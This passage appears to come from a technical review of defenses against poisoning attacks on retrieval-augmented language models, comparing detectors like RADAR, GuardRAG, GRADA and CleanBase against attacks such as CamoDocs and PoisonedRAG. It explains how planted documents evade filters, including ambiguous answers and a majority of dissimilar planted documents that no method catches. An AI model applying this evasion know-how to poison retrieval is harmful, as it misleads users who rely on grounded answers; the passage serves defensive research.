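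The attack's success also varies with the answering model. Against TrustRAG on HotpotQA, CamoDocs succeeded 24% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5, possibly because TrustRAG's second stage depends on the model's internal knowledge.

CamoDocs placed its documents closer to the benign ones than any other attack in this comparison did. Jung and colleagues didn't test it against GRADA or RAGSentinel, the methods this closeness should affect most.

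### Ambiguous answers

Chen and colleagues tested RADAR on RealtimeQA with a planted document that avoids a clear contradiction by supporting an ambiguous answer, in the style of "Schifrin or Williams". They took this attack from the work on ReliabilityRAG. Compared with an ordinary planted document, it changed the success rate very little:

| Documents and poisoned rank | Success, ordinary | Success, ambiguous | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, ambiguous |
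|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 documents, rank 1 | 11% | 10% | 69% | 69% |
| 10 documents, rank 10 | 5% | 6% | 75% | 74% |
| 50 documents, rank 1 | 5% | 8% | 72% | 72% |
| 50 documents, rank 25 | 3% | 5% | 76% | 75% |
| 50 documents, rank 50 | 3% | 5% | 76% | 74% |

RADAR may not have removed the ambiguous documents. "Schifrin or Williams" doesn't contradict "Schifrin", so keeping the document adds nothing to the energy that RADAR minimises, while removing it adds a small amount. In the running example, RADAR would therefore keep the document, but the attacker has given up most of the false claim to get it past the filter. The model would then receive five documents that credit Schifrin and one that allows for either composer, which is little support for the answer "Williams".

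Chen and colleagues planted only one document per question. Several ambiguous documents might have more influence, especially if few benign documents contain an answer.

### Which detectors cover each other's gaps

The running example suggests which methods could usefully work together. The table assumes that the contradiction filter reads every answer correctly and that GRADA runs without its question penalty:

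| Planted documents | CleanBase or GuardRAG | GRADA | ReliabilityRAG or RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, unlike the benign documents | Keeps it | Removes it | Removes it |
| Three of eight, very similar | Removes them | Keeps them | Removes them |
| Five of eight, very similar | Removes them | Keeps them | Keeps them |
| Five of eight, no more alike than benign documents | Keeps them | Keeps them | Keeps them |

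(For the groups in the first column, CleanBase's results assume that it has set its threshold from a large collection.)

Running GuardRAG first, then RADAR on the remaining documents, would cover the first three rows. With one planted document, GuardRAG would find no cluster, and RADAR would remove the document as a minority. With five similar ones, GuardRAG would remove them before RADAR could treat them as the consensus. This combination is only a proposal. RADAR also couldn't restore benign documents that GuardRAG wrongly removed.

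Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase together with MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved text. For white-box PoisonedRAG, the attack's average success rate was 43.0% with MetaSecAlign alone, 29.5% with CleanBase alone and 24.7% with both. For the black-box version, adding MetaSecAlign to CleanBase lowered the rate only from 8.3% to 7.2%. They didn't repeat this test with adaptive attacks.

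CleanBase and PromptGuard also miss different poisoned documents. For white-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, CleanBase missed 72.6% of them and PromptGuard missed 9.6%. On ArguAna, CleanBase missed 0.2% and PromptGuard missed 99.4%. If their errors were independent, flagging every document that either method flags would miss about 10% of poisoned documents on average across the six collections, but the results would include all of PromptGuard's false alarms. Jin and colleagues tested the two methods only separately.

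A search for copied questions might complement CleanBase better. CleanBase can't flag CorruptRAG's lone documents, but in Jung and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, such a search held the attack's success rate to 5.5%. When the attacker reworded the question, a language model that looked for paraphrases held it to 6.3%. CamoDocs still succeeded 75% of the time against the search and 73% against the language model.

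None of the methods in the table handles the case in its last row, where planted documents are the majority and are no more alike than benign ones. The geometric limit allows this, since five documents with a similarity of 0.85 to the question can have an average similarity to one another as low as 0.65, too low for GuardRAG to cluster them. CamoDocs comes closest to this case in practice, with ten planted documents per question. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 53% of the time against RobustRAG's voting and 29% against TrustRAG.
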